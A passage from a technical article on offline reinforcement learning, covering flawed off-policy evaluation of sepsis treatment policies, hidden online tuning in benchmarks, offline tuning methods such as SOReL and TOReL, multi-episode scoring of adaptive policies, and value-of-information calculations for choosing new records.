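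Those few patients are also unrepresentative. In one of the tests, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform all the others. The only records that matched it came from patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were less ill to begin with. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes a similar bias for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients.

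Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether a policy can be judged by how patients fared when their doses matched its recommendations. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses, and found it lowest where the two agreed. But a random policy and a no-treatment policy produced the same U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which can produce this pattern even if following the recommendations doesn't help.

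The size of the claimed improvement is another reason for doubt. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 13 steps, a policy under which nobody dies would have a value of about 88. The clinicians' 56.9 therefore implies a mortality of about 18 per cent, close to the recorded hospital mortality of 16.4 per cent, while the AI's 84.5 implies about 2 per cent. If the heavily weighted patients had short stays of about four steps, the AI's figure would be nearer 6 per cent. Either would be an extraordinary result from adjusting two treatments, so it is more likely that the estimate is unreliable.

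In 2019, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to a separate critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence about single decisions, but in the other 237 states clinicians chose it 5 per cent of the time or less, and a treatment chosen that rarely seldom appears several times in a row. They also argued that the bias towards untreated patients could not explain their result, because their policy recommended more vasopressor treatment than clinicians gave, which answers that objection but does not solve the problem of sample size.

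#### Newer medical results

The newest sepsis work stays closer to what clinicians do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to imitate clinicians, samples several treatments from it, and uses a separate value function to choose among them. With $N$ samples, the resulting policy is at most $N$ times as likely as the imitation model to choose any given treatment. The method also gives the exact probability of each of the 25 treatments, which is needed for importance weighting.

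On held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value exceeded the clinicians' value by 0.214 on the paper's reward scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying near the imitator does not guarantee that the data cover every selected action. With four samples per decision, the policy can make an action at most 4 times as likely as the imitator does, but over 13 decisions these factors could multiply to 67 million. The paper's evaluation caps large importance ratios, which reduces variance but adds bias. The resulting policy is a better-supported candidate for a trial, but all the evidence for it is still retrospective.

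Restricting when the policy gives advice can help more. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* makes recommendations about low blood pressure only where similar patients had received several reasonable treatments. Its effective sample sizes were more than half the dataset, whereas earlier attempts had reached a few hundred patients or fewer. The drawback is that the policy gives no advice in the other cases.

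Even good coverage does not help if the analyst has distorted the records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied the common practice of grouping hospital events into fixed time intervals. In real intensive-care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment it prompted fell in the same interval, grouping reversed their apparent order over 70 per cent of the time. They then trained agents to control insulin for 30 virtual patients. With four-hour intervals, every agent did worse than the policy that produced the data. On the grouped data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, but it was reasonably accurate on data with the original timing.

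The experiment simulated diabetes, so its figures may not apply to sepsis, but four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research too. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

### Hidden tuning in the true environment

Benchmark researchers can avoid off-policy evaluation by running a policy in the simulator that produced the log, but tuning a method this way uses online interaction even though the method is called offline. Ni, Derman and colleagues tuned NEUBAY this way, and so were the methods they compare it with. Each of their runs ends with 20 test episodes, which can last up to 1,000 steps in many tasks, so comparing ten settings once each can take 200,000 steps in the simulator.

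The tests can provide data that the log lacks. With the $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ prior, the size of the uncertainty penalty determines which route the agent takes. An analyst who deploys one agent for each route and keeps the better one also collects side-street data, which neither agent had in training.

Reporting the best score from several settings also inflates the result. If 20 settings all have a true score of 60 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest measured score will be about 79 on average. Retesting the chosen setting on new episodes and training runs would remove this inflation, but the choice would still have relied on tests in the true environment.

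### Tuning and evaluating offline

Fellows and colleagues designed a method called SOReL to avoid this interaction. It has three stages:

1. Train an ensemble of models on the log. Choose the model settings that make the posterior information loss small, with its error and variance parts about equal, as described earlier.
2. For each candidate setting of the policy-training algorithm, train a recurrent policy on models drawn from the ensemble.
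3. Run each policy in the ensemble's models. Keep the setting with the highest median return, and report that median as the performance estimate, with the spread of returns as its uncertainty.

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on five simulated tasks and compared its estimates with FQE's on two of them. For a running robot, the average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for FQE, counting only datasets on which SOReL's own diagnostic showed good calibration. For a hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550. To make the comparison possible, the team reset the policy's memory at every step, so these figures do not measure how well SOReL predicts the benefit of adaptation.

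A companion method, TOReL, uses the same kind of ensemble to rank settings for other offline algorithms. Its predicted returns need only put the settings in the right order. They had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks with a comparison against FQE, an off-policy evaluation method, TOReL's predictions correlated this well on six and FQE's on four. In four other comparisons, an online tuning method needed 5,000 to 36,000 extra samples from the true environment to match TOReL's choice, and in a fifth it did not match it within its budget.

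These results are encouraging for logs with broad coverage, like those Fellows and colleagues collected to test SOReL. They acknowledge that poor coverage unavoidably biases value estimates, and they treat high variance across the ensemble as the warning sign. But if all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way, the variance will stay low and the analyst will get no warning. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted return may even favour policies that exploit these shared errors.

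The median can also hide a large risk. Suppose the posterior gives the side street a 60 per cent chance of an on-time rate of 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of a rate of 0. Always taking it then gives a median of 17 on-time arrivals in 20 trips but an average of only 10.8. An analyst selecting by the median would choose it over the main road's 12, contrary to the Bayesian objective. Fellows and colleagues note that the analyst can use the mean or a lower quantile instead.

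### Scoring several episodes

Scoring a policy on a single test episode gives it little credit for learning from experience. In a September 2026 position paper, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that when a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. They call the result an adaptive policy prior. It must have memory, explore uncertain actions, and correct its mistakes.

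They propose scoring a policy over $K$ episodes in each test environment:

$$J_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_K \mid \pi, M]\,\big].$$

Here $G_k$ is the return in episode $k$, with discounting restarted at the start of each episode, and the outer average is over a distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ of test environments. The policy may remember earlier episodes. Ni, Jain and colleagues also want the returns reported episode by episode, to show how fast the policy improves. Good actions should be rare in some logs and missing from others. The test environments should include the one that produced the log and changed versions of that environment.

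If each trip in the two-route example is an episode, the choice of $K$ can reverse the ranking. With a uniform distribution over the side street's rate, trying the side street earns 0.5 on the first trip and the main road earns 0.6, so a one-episode benchmark ranks the main road higher. Over 20 episodes, the best adaptive policy earns 12.97 and the main road 11.96. The choice of $P_{\text{test}}$, which is much like an analyst's choice of prior, can also reverse the ranking. If the side street's rate is 0.3 in every test environment, the same adaptive policy earns 11.3, less than the main road.

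One of three opposing views that Ni, Jain and colleagues discuss is that conservatism should remain the main principle, because value estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the dataset and mistakes can be dangerous. They reply that a policy can adapt and still be moderately conservative, and that long rollouts can also control overestimation. Their reply is reasonable where mistakes are recoverable, but not where the action is giving a patient an untried drug.

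On the second view, offline training should provide only a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later online learning. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept this when interaction is plentiful, but argue that when it is scarce, a policy that gives an action almost no probability may take a long time to rediscover it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning in language models often reweights existing behaviours more than it produces new ones. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a different kind of training.

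The third view is that offline methods already adapt, since many use memory or plan during deployment. Ni, Jain and colleagues answer that these methods usually stay within the behaviours in the log, so they have little chance to learn about anything else. They acknowledge that work on adaptability has mostly used bandit problems and modified versions of existing tasks. Their paper has no new experiments, but the benchmarks it proposes would be a good way to test its position.

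### Choosing the next records

Before deployment, an analyst may be able to ask for a few more records. The value of information is how much those records are expected to improve the best policy's return:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D, e\big]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big],$$

where $e$ is the new data, whose outcome the analyst doesn't yet know. It is never negative, because the agent can ignore the new data, but the analyst must still subtract the cost of collecting them.

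Suppose the driver can make one side-street trip for the log, and a static agent will then choose one route for all 20 trips. With a uniform prior:

1. Without the extra trip, the agent takes the main road and expects 11.96 on-time arrivals.
2. With probability 1/2, the logged trip is on time. The side street's expected rate rises to 2/3, so the agent switches and expects 13.33.
3. With probability 1/2, the trip is late. The expected rate falls to 1/3, so the agent keeps to the main road and expects 11.96.

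The average is 12.65, so the single record is worth 0.69 arrivals. Taking the side street once gives up only about 0.1 expected arrivals, so it is well worth asking the driver to do it. If the driver normally takes the side street once in 1,000 trips, asking also avoids an average wait of 1,000 trips for one such record.

One more main-road trip is worth nothing to this agent, because neither outcome would change its choice. Even 100 more are worth less than a thousandth of an arrival. They would make the estimate of the main road's rate more precise, but that estimate almost certainly would not fall below 0.5.

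The logged side-street trip is worth only about 0.16 arrivals to an adaptive agent, because the agent can try the street and respond to the result. New records therefore matter most when the deployed policy can't learn, or when the first trial would be safer under supervision than after deployment.

The value also depends on the prior and on the number of records. The table gives the expected gain for the static agent, in on-time arrivals:

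| Prior on the side street | 1 trip | 2 trips | 10 trips | Unlimited trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{Beta}(1,3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ | 0.69 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

With either of the stronger priors, one trip cannot change the agent's choice, but ten trips can. An analyst who considers only one trip at a time would wrongly conclude that no data are worth collecting, so the calculation should include batches of different sizes.

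In a larger problem, the analyst can approximate the same calculation with an ensemble of models. For each candidate state-action pair, the analyst draws one model, simulates some records from it, updates the weights of all the models, and finds the best policy under the new weights. Repeating this many times gives the average gain. Retraining a policy for every simulated dataset would be slow, so the analyst can instead compare a short list of policies trained in advance. The estimated gain will be too low if the best policy for the new data is missing from the list.

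The calculation also assigns no value to collecting data on an uncovered action if every model agrees about it, even when they are all wrong. Computing the policy's largest regret over the consistent set avoids this problem. Always taking the main road has a largest regret of 8 arrivals, all of it from not knowing the side street's rate, so only side-street records can reduce it substantially. This check needs no prior, but it can lead the analyst to collect data on actions that are very unlikely to be good.

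Hospitals cannot casually try new treatments on patients to collect data. They could start with cases where clinicians already disagree and run a trial that randomly assigns patients to treatments doctors consider reasonable. This would add records of the less common choices. The assignment probabilities would also be known, so importance weighting would no longer depend on estimating how doctors chose treatments.
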